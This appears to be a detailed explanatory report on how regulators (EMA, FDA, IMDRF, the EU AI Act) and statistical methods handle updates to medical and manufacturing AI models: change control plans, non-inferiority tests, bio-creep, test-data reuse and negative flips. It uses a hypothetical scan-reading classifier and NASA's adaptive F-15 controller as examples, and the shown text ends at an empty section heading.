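The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), whose inspectors' working group leads the drafting. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the drafters to replace the exclusion with requirements. It argued that companies should be able to use adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if they evaluate the models rigorously and justify the risk. ISPE also complained that the draft classifies applications as either critical or non-critical, although risk comes in degrees, and that this classification depends on "direct impact", which the draft doesn't define.

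ISPE is right about the definition. For example, a model might decide which production records a quality reviewer reads first. It doesn't reject batches, but a record at the bottom of the pile may get less attention. The draft gives no way to tell whether that impact is direct, so a cautious company would probably treat the model as critical and give it up.

The case for admitting adaptive models is weaker. ISPE points to better measures for uncertain and generative outputs, such as whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a good score would apply only to the version tested, and an adaptive model soon changes.

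Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, approaches the dispute from the other side and asks whether a company could apply the draft's controls to a language model if the ban fell. He finds trouble with four of them:

- The company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data that it never saw.
- It can ask the model to explain an answer, but the explanation is more model output and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
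- The probability a model gives to its words doesn't measure whether they are true, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person may let confident errors through.
- The supplier may change a hosted model without the company knowing, so the company has nothing it can freeze.

A company could solve the last problem by running a downloadable model on its own machines. That would not help with the other three.

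Drapeau nonetheless thinks the industry is asking the wrong question. People also give different answers on different days, and manufacturers manage this under GMP through training, procedures, monitoring and named responsibility. He proposes qualifying each combination of person, system version and task, and reassessing it when any part changes.

This is a sensible unit to test, but the comparison with people is limited. Tired inspectors tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a model makes the same one, and a supplier's update can change all the copies overnight. Drapeau's scheme also requires somebody to know when the version has changed, so it still needs a fixed version.

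The draft already allows a company to test a model less if the model only advises a human operator. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use and monitor the operator's performance. For a critical process, a person may have to review every output.

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 in response to the objections. Its chair of inspectors, Brendan Cuddy, told O'Connell (2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*) that the drafters had to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic models and focus instead on a model's impact on quality and safety and how to reduce its risks.

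In *Good manufacturing practice*, the workshop's announcement, EMA asked the experts how a company should validate an adaptive model, and whether *guardrails* (separate controls that block or flag bad outputs) can reliably contain invented data. It asked how guardrails stay effective when the model is updated or retrained, since a guardrail tuned to the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

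EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave all six topics on the first day to speakers from three industry associations, including ISPE, which presented on validation. The drafting group then reviewed the contributions in a closed session.

The exclusion may be relaxed, but the published position had not changed by early November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan is to send a final text to the Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, give early 2027 for publication.

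### How a predetermined change control plan works

In the United States, a device manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get that authorisation in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, FDA reviews both, and the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without seeking authorisation again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

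FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for an AI device, and FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators try to align their rules, has since published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a common outline for plans covering all medical software. The outline is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

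FDA and IMDRF divide a plan into the same three parts under slightly different names.

**The description of changes** lists what the manufacturer intends to alter and why. FDA regards three kinds of change as potentially suitable: retraining that improves measured performance, new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, and some changes in use, such as a version for a particular patient group within the population already authorised. Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. FDA recommends that the description include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

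**The change plan**, which FDA calls the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. FDA's version covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself (August 2025 guidance, summarised by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). The manufacturer specifies which parts of the model may change during retraining and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift. It also sets the test data, metrics and acceptance criteria in advance, and must test what it did not intend to change.

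**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and all of them together. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changes, which is a good reason to keep the list short. If a manufacturer can make or skip each of five independent changes, the device has 32 possible versions, not counting differences in the order of the changes or repeated retraining. No manufacturer will test all 32 beforehand, and IMDRF asks for a description of the cumulative effect only "where possible".

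The parts of the protocol have to connect. FDA suggests a table with a row for each change and a column for each part, so that a reviewer can see which test supports which change and whether any change lacks a test.

### Which version, in which hospital, and who pressed the button

Both the plan and the device need version numbers. FDA cites the plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter to prevent later disputes over which text it approved. A manufacturer will generally need a new authorisation to change the plan, for example to relax an acceptance criterion. IMDRF reports that some jurisdictions may allow minor changes to a plan without one.

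A device's instructions have to describe the version its users have, so FDA advises manufacturers to leave out changes that they have planned but not yet made. The version also matters to competitors, because many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a PCCP, the manufacturer of the new one must compare it with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only once FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise a manufacturer could base its comparison on a version that FDA had never examined.

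Changes may be *global*, where every copy of the device gets the same update, or *local*, where copies differ between hospitals or even between patients. A local change can fit a hospital's scanners and patients better, but each version needs its own evidence, and 50 hospitals with their own adaptations have 50 versions. In the scan-reading example, chance alone will often move the sensitivity measured on one month's cases by three points or more in either direction, so the hospital could not tell within a month whether a small adaptation had done harm. A global update might also overwrite a hospital's adaptation or combine badly with it. IMDRF warns manufacturers to think carefully about how local and global changes interact, and notes that some jurisdictions may not allow local changes within a single institution or for single patients.

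Changes may also be *manual* or *automatic*. A manual change involves a human decision at some step, while software makes an automatic change by itself. An adaptive model in the strict sense changes automatically. FDA is willing to consider plans for such models, and recommends that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates may go and consult the agency first. Healthcare Dive reported that by November 2024 FDA had authorised PCCPs through all three of its main routes to market, but had not authorised any adaptive AI device.

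### When a change fails its test

If a retrained model misses an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change. FDA wants the plan to state this, and IMDRF expects a mechanism that prevents the model's release.

FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test only if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, a faulty disk has corrupted a tenth of the test images. But the exception also gives the manufacturer a motive to find such a cause, and a model that narrowly failed may pass the second time by luck. A careful plan would therefore list in advance the faults that justify a repeat and require the manufacturer to keep both results on file.

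If a manufacturer releases a change without following the plan, FDA treats this as a deviation, which would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law. The agency can respond with seizure or an injunction. Deciding not to make a change listed in the plan is not a deviation.

FDA does not intend to reassess the adequacy of changes that a manufacturer has made under its plan. When the manufacturer later submits something else, the agency asks for a summary of those changes so that it understands the current device. FDA therefore reviews the method before the new version exists, and the manufacturer alone applies that method to the new version. The manufacturer must keep records under its quality system. This avoids the delay of a new submission, but it also removes an outside reviewer who might have noticed that a test set was out of date or that data had been excluded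 in a way that favoured the new version.

An authorised change doesn't affect the manufacturer's permission, but the hospital ran its retrospective and shadow tests on the previous version. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can read the new labelling before an update, opt out of the update, or restore a previous version. A hospital that wants time for a shadow run would benefit from having these options in its contract.

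### A plan for the scan-reading classifier

One hypothetical device in FDA's guidance is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, so long as sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and tells users. In another, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim that the device makes them.

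A short plan for the scan-reading classifier could follow the same pattern. Suppose that its original authorisation covers adults only.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model on newly labelled scans of adults, from scanner types already authorised, to reduce false alarms |
| What stays fixed | The intended use, the model's architecture and the type of scan |
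| Release | Manual and global, at most twice a year, with a month's notice to hospitals |
| Test data | 2,000 true cases and 4,000 non-cases, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Threshold | Specificity of at least 92%, and sensitivity no more than 2 percentage points below that of the version first authorised |
| If the test fails | Record the result and keep the current version |
| Outside the plan | Reading scans of children |

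Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. At the hospital, raising specificity from 90% to 92% removes 38 of the 190 false alarms a month. In return, the plan accepts up to two more missed cases a month, and somebody has to justify that trade-off to the regulator before the manufacturer trains an updated model.

Suppose the first retrained model has a specificity of 93% and a sensitivity of 89%. False alarms fall to 133 a month and missed cases rise from 10 to 11, so the model meets the threshold, provided the test was large enough to rule out a lucky result. The next model has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 86%. It would halve the original model's false alarms, to 95 a month, but miss 14 cases, so it fails. The manufacturer may believe the hospital would gladly accept those figures, but it would have to argue that in a new submission rather than under this plan.

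The plan requires each new version's sensitivity to be compared with that of the version first authorised, because small permitted losses could otherwise add up over successive updates. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version.

The plan doesn't cover children, even if the retrained model reads their scans well, because neither the test set nor the authorised population includes them. If the original authorisation had covered all ages, the plan could have listed a version retrained for children, with its own test. It could also have listed a new type of scanner. Whether a plan can cover a change therefore depends partly on how broadly the manufacturer defined the original use.

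Collecting the test data is the hardest part. One hospital would need 20 months to collect 2,000 true cases. Ten hospitals would need two months, plus 30 days for the last labels. The manufacturer also can't reuse the same 6,000 scans indefinitely, for the same reason that a vial-inspection team can't keep testing on the same vials.

### The EU AI Act's rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea in much less detail. The provider of a high-risk system must check it against the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment") before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

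Under Article 43, a change to the design or performance of a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the technical means by which the provider keeps the system compliant as it changes.

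The EU's AI Act can allow an adaptive system in a high-risk use, whereas the draft annex on medicines would exclude it from critical manufacturing. In the United States, the FDA authorises every predetermined change control plan. Under the AI Act, an outside body examines the predetermined changes only where the Act requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. The same company may then write the list of permitted changes, find it adequate and decide that a later change falls within it.

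Under the Act, a hospital or other user that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it. A hospital that retrains the scan-reading classifier on its own patients' data without the manufacturer's involvement may therefore become a provider unintentionally.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At the June 2026 meeting that EMA minuted, the Commission's staff agreed to analyse what the package's final text would mean for medicines regulation. That text determines which date applies to a particular product.

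### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan works best for changes that a manufacturer expects to make repeatedly, such as retraining on recent data or adding the next model of scanner, because the manufacturer knows in advance what will change and how to recognise a good result. Many of the changes that cause problems in deployed systems are less predictable.

Suppose pathologists narrow the definition of the disease in the scan-reading example, so that some cases no longer count as disease. The classifier now flags healthy people, and the manufacturer retrains it with the new labels. But the plan's test set still has the old labels, so the better the retrained model follows the new definition, the more of the old disease cases it leaves unflagged, and the more likely it is to fail the sensitivity test. If it fails, the manufacturer can't release the correct update under the plan until the test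 set is relabelled. If the plan didn't provide for relabelling, that would itself be a change to the plan and would probably need authorisation.

A manufacturer might respond by writing a broader plan, with an entry such as "retrain as needed to maintain performance". A regulator can't assess that entry because it doesn't specify what the new model will do or what would count as maintaining performance. FDA does accept that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. IMDRF expects that a plan will lengthen preparation and raise the initial cost. It suggests that a manufacturer worried about a late launch could leave the plan out at first and submit it with its first change to the device.

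Authorising changes in advance is even harder for products built on a supplier's foundation model. A manufacturer could try to list "the supplier releases a new model" as a permitted change and promise to rerun all its tests. Even if the tests were good, the manufacturer would know nothing about the data or the retraining, which are two of the four things that FDA expects a protocol to cover. It also could not keep the current version after a failed test if the supplier had already withdrawn that version. EMA touched on the same weakness when it asked its workshop how companies could keep changes visible, and suppliers open to audit, when the AI runs in somebody else's cloud.

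The manufacturer of such a product needs an agreement with the supplier before it writes a plan for changes. The agreement would require the supplier to keep a named version running for a fixed period, announce its replacement, and offer both versions long enough for the manufacturer to test the new one. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer can run a downloadable model itself, or keep the product out of uses where an untested change could hurt someone.

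## Testing an update against the version it replaces

A manufacturer that can run the old and new versions side by side still has to decide whether the new one is good enough to release. One option is a *superiority* test, which accepts an update only if the data show, at a chosen error rate, that it is better than the old version. Many useful updates would fail this test. For example, an update may reduce false alarms without changing sensitivity, and it would then fail a superiority test on sensitivity however much data the manufacturer collected.

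A *non-inferiority* test is less strict. The manufacturer sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old one, and accepts the update if the data rule out a larger loss.

This is stricter than finding "no significant difference". Suppose the old version of the scan-reading classifier flags 90 of 100 true cases and the new version flags 86 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true loss of more than 11 points. If a manufacturer only had to avoid a significant difference, it could pass by testing on very few cases.

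### The acceptability rule

A classifier has at least two *endpoints*, or measures of performance, and an update may improve one at the expense of the other. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, combine the two kinds of test. They call an update acceptable if no endpoint is worse by more than its margin and at least one endpoint is better. If m is a version's score on an endpoint and ε is the margin for that endpoint, then:

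- for every endpoint, m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε;
- for at least one endpoint, m(new) > m(old).

Suppose the old classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and both margins are 2 points. A version with 89% sensitivity and 93% specificity is acceptable. A version with 86% sensitivity and 95% specificity is unacceptable because it loses too much sensitivity. A version with 89% sensitivity and 90% specificity is also unacceptable because neither measure has improved.

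The rule can also accept a change that doesn't make the model better at telling cases from non-cases. For example, a manufacturer might raise the threshold for flagging a scan, lowering sensitivity to 89% and raising specificity to 91%, and the update would pass. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing margins that favour real improvements over such trades, though no fixed margin can exclude all of them.

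### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Suppose the supplier releases ten updates, each with a sensitivity 1.5 points below its predecessor's and a slightly higher specificity. If the supplier applies the 2-point margin to the version each update replaces, all ten pass. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, and the hospital misses 25 cases a month instead of 10. If the supplier measured the margin from the original version, the first update (88.5%) would pass and the second (87%) would fail.

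Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for software, because developers can change it quickly and easily.

More data would make the decline easier, because each loss is within the margin and a larger test is more likely to show that. Suppose two versions are tested on the same 620 true cases and disagree on 4% of them. An update that is 1.5 points worse would pass only about 15% of the time, because the data would rarely rule out a 2-point loss. With 10,000 cases, it would pass about 80% of the time.

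The risk of wrongly accepting an update by chance also grows with repeated testing. Suppose the supplier proposes an update every month for a year, and each one is just bad enough that the hospital should refuse it. A test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the probability of refusing all twelve is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, so the probability of accepting at least one is 46%.

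### Policies for a stream of updates

Feng and colleagues compared policies for handling a long series of proposed updates. *Baseline* requires each candidate to be acceptable relative to the version first approved, while *Reset* requires it to be acceptable relative to the version in use. Both policies apply a 5% error rate to each test but don't limit the errors that accumulate over many tests.

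Two further policies do limit them. The first, aACP-BAC, is an automatic algorithm change protocol that controls the "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved earlier. The policy works as follows:

1. When the developer proposes a version, the manufacturer tests it on cases collected from then on. It checks the results at intervals, up to a maximum waiting time, and divides the test's error rate among these checks.
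2. The manufacturer compares the candidate with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Because it makes each comparison only after a pass on the one before, it can use the test's full error rate for each.
3. If another version gains approval while the candidate is waiting, the manufacturer adds that version to the list of comparisons.
4. A candidate that passes every comparison replaces the version in use.
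5. The error rates of the tests within a sliding window of time must add up to no more than a fixed budget. Each new test uses some of the budget, and the manufacturer gets that share back when the test leaves the window.

Feng and colleagues set a budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 periods. If the periods were months, this would allow about one bad approval every six years on average. A manufacturer that split the budget evenly would test each candidate at an error rate of a little over 1%. An endless window would be safer in principle, but the manufacturer would never recover any of its budget and would eventually be unable to approve anything.

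The other policy, aACP-BABR, controls "bad approval and benchmark ratios". An approved version becomes a *benchmark* if it shows superiority to the previous benchmark, with no margin for loss. The policy limits expected bad approvals in proportion to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, so it allows more errors as the developer makes real progress. It limits bad benchmarks in the same way. Feng and colleagues based these limits on benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could collect any number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

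Each simulation had 50 runs, with margins of 5 points for sensitivity and specificity. The table gives the sensitivity results; the specificity results were similar.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Retraining on more data: average over the run | Large improvements: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
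| Accept everything | Close to guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the steady-decline simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one endpoint and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing endpoint alternating from one proposal to the next. Reset approved about nine updates, which left the model roughly 7 points below the original on both endpoints.

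In the rise-and-fall simulation, proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately worsened and improved, 10 periods at a time. Baseline did badly this time because, once the approved versions were about 10 points better than the original, a proposal could be much worse than them and still pass a comparison with the original. Baseline approved more than 40 updates, with as many as 6.3 bad approvals in a 15-period window.

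FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor amounts to using Baseline and Reset together. This would stop a steady decline from the original level, but a manufacturer could still lose an earlier improvement. Suppose the scan-reading classifier improved to 95% sensitivity and then lost 1.5 points with each update. Four such updates would pass both comparisons and lower sensitivity to 89%. Under aACP-BAC, the manufacturer would also compare each candidate with the 95% version, and would reject the second update.

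The stricter policies delay good updates. When the developer retrained its model on a growing dataset, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but aACP-BAC took longer to reach that level and so had a lower average sensitivity. Accepting every update works best if all of them are good, which nobody can know beforehand. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

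### When the population changes

The guarantees of aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues let the population change so much that the ranking of the versions kept changing. aACP-BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, because bad updates looked good when they were tested. When the population changed but the ranking didn't, aACP-BAC still controlled errors.

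Changes in the data can also hide an update's effect. Suppose the old classifier had a sensitivity of 90% on last year's scans but only 86% on this year's, and the new version scores 89% on this year's. The hospital's records show a fall from 90% to 89%, although the update raised sensitivity on this year's scans by three points. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at FDA, 2026) proposes reporting three measures to separate these effects. *Learning* is the model's improvement on current data, *potential* is the shift in performance due to the change in the data, and *retention* is how well the model preserves what it learned before.

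*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes approving updates faster or slower depending on conditions. The method, called learning to approve, runs several approval strategies at once, from accepting every update immediately to using no model at all. After each batch of labelled cases, it gives more weight to the strategies whose choices led to smaller errors. The system can also abstain for a fixed penalty, which in a hospital would mean leaving a scan to a radiologist.

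If the population changes by only a limited amount from one period to the next, the system's expected average loss can't exceed the loss from abstaining plus a margin. In four simulations with different patterns of change, the best fixed strategy varied, but a version of the method that searched over 12 strategies always did about as well as the best fixed one or better.

The evidence from real data is less striking. Feng used ten years of records to simulate quarterly retraining of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. A frozen model's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Learning to approve and simple repeated tests both kept the average near 0.08, but accepting every update did slightly better, at 0.075. The population changed slowly and retraining usually helped, so the simulation did little to test the method's protection against bad updates.

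The method would also be awkward for a hospital to use. It blends the outputs of several versions, with weights that keep changing, so the hospital would have to save the weights to know which blend had read a given scan. The guarantee also covers average loss over the whole period, so the system could perform very badly for a month without violating it.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A test of sensitivity uses only the true cases. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, and an 80% chance (the *power*) of accepting a version that is truly as good as the old one, the usual approximation is:

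cases needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance ÷ margin²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the error rate and the power. The square of a 2-point margin is 0.0004. The variance depends on how the manufacturer runs the comparison.

Suppose each version reads scans from a separate group of patients and both have a sensitivity of 90%. Each version contributes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.18. The manufacturer then needs about 2,800 patients with the condition for each version.

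If the new version runs in shadow deployment, both versions can read the same scans. Cases that both catch or both miss cancel out, so only disagreements affect the comparison. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), a study of updates to search tools, gives the variance for such a comparison as the share of cases the update fixes, plus the share it breaks, minus the square of the difference between the two. If the update fixes 2% of true cases and breaks another 2%, the variance is 0.04, and the manufacturer needs only about 620 true cases.

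At 100 true cases a month, the hospital would need more than four and a half years to collect two separate groups of 2,800. It could collect 620 shared cases in just over six months, and would then wait 30 days for the last labels. If the supplier proposed an update every month, it would have proposed several more before the hospital could judge the first.

One month's 100 true cases would include only about four on which the two versions disagree. A sample that small could establish non-inferiority only within a margin of about 5 points, which would allow sensitivity to fall to 85%. Specificity is much easier to test, because the hospital scans 1,900 people without the disease each month. With the same margin and rate of disagreement, it would have scanned enough of them in about ten days. A monthly test can therefore give good evidence about false alarms but only poor evidence about missed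 disease.

Seven similar hospitals could pool their cases and test an update on a month's scans. To limit the chance of accepting a harmful update to 5% over twelve tests, they could set each test's error rate at 5%/12, or about 0.4%. Each test would then need about 1,200 true cases, which would take twelve hospitals instead of seven. Alternatively, the supplier could release updates less often, as in the earlier plan, which allows two a year.

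That plan requires a test on 2,000 true cases. Suppose the original version catches 90% of them and an update catches 89%. If both versions read the same scans and disagree on 4% of them, the data rule out a loss of more than about 1.7 points, so the update meets the 2-point margin. If the 90% figure came from 2,000 different patients, the data would rule out only losses of more than about 2.6 points, and the same update would fail.

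### Testing repeatedly on the same cases

A stored test set avoids the wait for new cases. The supplier can run every candidate on the same 2,000 true cases and have a result within a day. But, as with the vial inspectors' test images, later candidates may come to fit those particular cases.

This can happen even if the developer learns only whether each update passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever one passed, pushed the model further in that direction. With a 10% error rate for each test, at least one inferior update passed in 75% of the simulations. The tests indicated that the area under the ROC curve had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025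 on average.

The remedy in that paper starts by telling the developer only whether each update is approved or denied. The developer can then react to the test data in only two ways after each decision, so the possible series of updates form a branching tree. The developer can divide the total error rate among all the branches, which is safe but wasteful because some of it goes to branches that are never taken. The paper's improved method reduces this waste by passing the error rate of each successful test on to later tests and by allowing for the similarity between successive models.

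The improvement matters when updates are mostly good. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, the simple division approved an average of two updates and the most efficient method approved 5.5. The final models had areas under the curve of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply a similar method, REUSE, to AI agents that improve a system by repeatedly changing it and checking a benchmark. In each of 200 rounds of their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classified forest cover. They then measured the true effect of each accepted change on 50,000 examples that no method had used.

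With a test set of 2,000 examples, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted brought no true improvement. REUSE accepted no such changes across its 30 runs. A simple paired test at a 5% error rate accepted only four among roughly 190 changes, so most of the benefit came from requiring a statistical test at all.

The false improvements did little lasting damage in this experiment. Choosing the highest-scoring change each time raised the final accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. Sun and colleagues note that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows for. But final accuracy doesn't reflect the effect on people served by a worse version before it was replaced. The classifier's patients would therefore have more reason to avoid false improvements than a developer who cares only about the end result.

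REUSE also becomes stricter the longer the same test set is used. Suppose the supplier of the scan-reading classifier proposes one update a month, tests each for improved sensitivity on the same 2,000 true cases, and wants a total error rate of 5%. If versions disagree on 4% of cases, the formula in Sun and colleagues' paper implies that the first update would need to improve sensitivity by about 1.4 percentage points to pass reliably. By the twelfth month, after three acceptances, a new version would need an improvement of about 2.6 points. At some point, it becomes cheaper to collect new cases.

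### Updates that break what used to work

An update can pass all these tests and still fail on cases that the old version got right. Suppose that, of every hundred true cases, a new version of the scan-reading classifier catches four that the old one missed but misses three that the old one caught. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 91%. If the newly missed cases all come from patients with implants, those patients are much worse off, and doctors who have learned to trust the classifier on such scans have no warning.

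A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Irankhah and Arif counted negative flips when replacing a keyword search tool with three newer tools based on neural networks. Such tools find the documents that a language model uses to answer a question, much as the assistant that drafts discharge letters searches its guidelines. On 648 financial questions, the old tool placed a relevant passage in its top ten results for 306, and one of the new tools did so for 462. The new tool gained 184 questions but lost 28, or 9% of the old tool's successes. Every replacement they tested improved the total but failed on some questions that the old tool had handled.

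An update can raise a language model's overall accuracy and still introduce many new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but got wrong 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same update raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and Qwen3 got wrong only 2.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

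Part of the difference probably arose because the old version had guessed some answers correctly, and losing a lucky guess is less serious than losing a skill. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without working through them, and most of the answers that changed from right to wrong were ones in which the old model had little confidence.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to separate real changes from chance. Qwen3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 overall. It was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law, where the older model was the better choice despite its lower overall score. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 overall but declined in physics.

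Asking each question only once was an unreliable way to detect these changes. For the Llama models, Cacioli found that it missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and that 25% of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. He estimates that three answers per question would give a fairly reliable comparison. All these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for today's largest models.

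Testing the average also takes more cases when the versions disagree often. Sheng and Lu's figures imply that exactly one of the two Qwen versions was right on about 26% of the multiple-choice questions. At that rate, a paired test with a 2-point margin would need about 4,100 questions, compared with 620 cases for the classifier.

A manufacturer can add a limit on newly broken cases, called negative flips, to its acceptance criteria. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a training method that requires the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a chosen constant. A limit of zero would block almost any substantial update. Even small adjustments to the old search tool's settings broke two to four of its 306 successes on the financial questions. A more practical rule would allow a small number of negative flips overall and none in a short list of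 critical cases.

Developers can also reduce the number of broken cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that broken cases are most likely when an image classifier has to learn new categories, and proposes training that preserves how clearly the model separates the old categories. Irankhah and Arif combined the old and new search results without increasing the number of passages. On one set of questions, this cut the broken cases from 97 to 23, but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873.

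Another approach is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three combinations of update and task. Their signals based on comparing the two versions clearly raised accuracy in only one combination. The new model's confidence predicted well which multiple-choice answers the update had broken when the researchers already knew that the old model had been right, but it was much less useful without that knowledge, which a deployed system would not have.

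For products built on language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the manufacturer rerun a fixed set of important tasks and past failures after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the product ranks documents, and after major changes to the documents themselves. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private information, but don't require identical text, since wording may vary harmlessly. If developers tune each update until it passes, the set becomes another overused test set, which can still show that an old failure has returned but gives little evidence about cases outside it.

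## Systems that learn while they operate

All of these tests need a new version that stays unchanged long enough to test, and an adaptive model may never stay unchanged that long. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural networks could adjust their own weights 80 times a second. This could produce 4,800 versions a minute, and nobody could test each one before it helped fly the aircraft.

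The draft European rules for medicine manufacturing would avoid this problem by excluding adaptive models from critical work. Engineers who want to use an adaptive model have to check how it learns and set limits that apply no matter what it learns, as NASA's engineers tried to do.

### How the F-15's networks learned

NASA wanted a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A conventional controller has fixed settings, chosen for a healthy aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a system that added learning to such a controller:

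1. When the pilot moves the stick, a "reference model" calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond.
2. The conventional controller works out which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response.
3. The system measures the error, which is the gap between the desired and actual responses.
4. The networks add corrections to the controller's commands and adjust their weights to reduce the error.

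The system doesn't need to know what has broken. Its three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, had only 7, 6 and 10 weights. Each network multiplied its inputs by its weights and added up the results. The learning rule for each weight was roughly:

rate of change of weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight)

G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero, which helps stop it growing indefinitely. The engineers also capped the weights and gave the networks a "dead zone" so that the networks ignored small errors. They set the size of the dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in a simulator during moderately aggressive manoeuvres with no failures.

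### Checking the learning process

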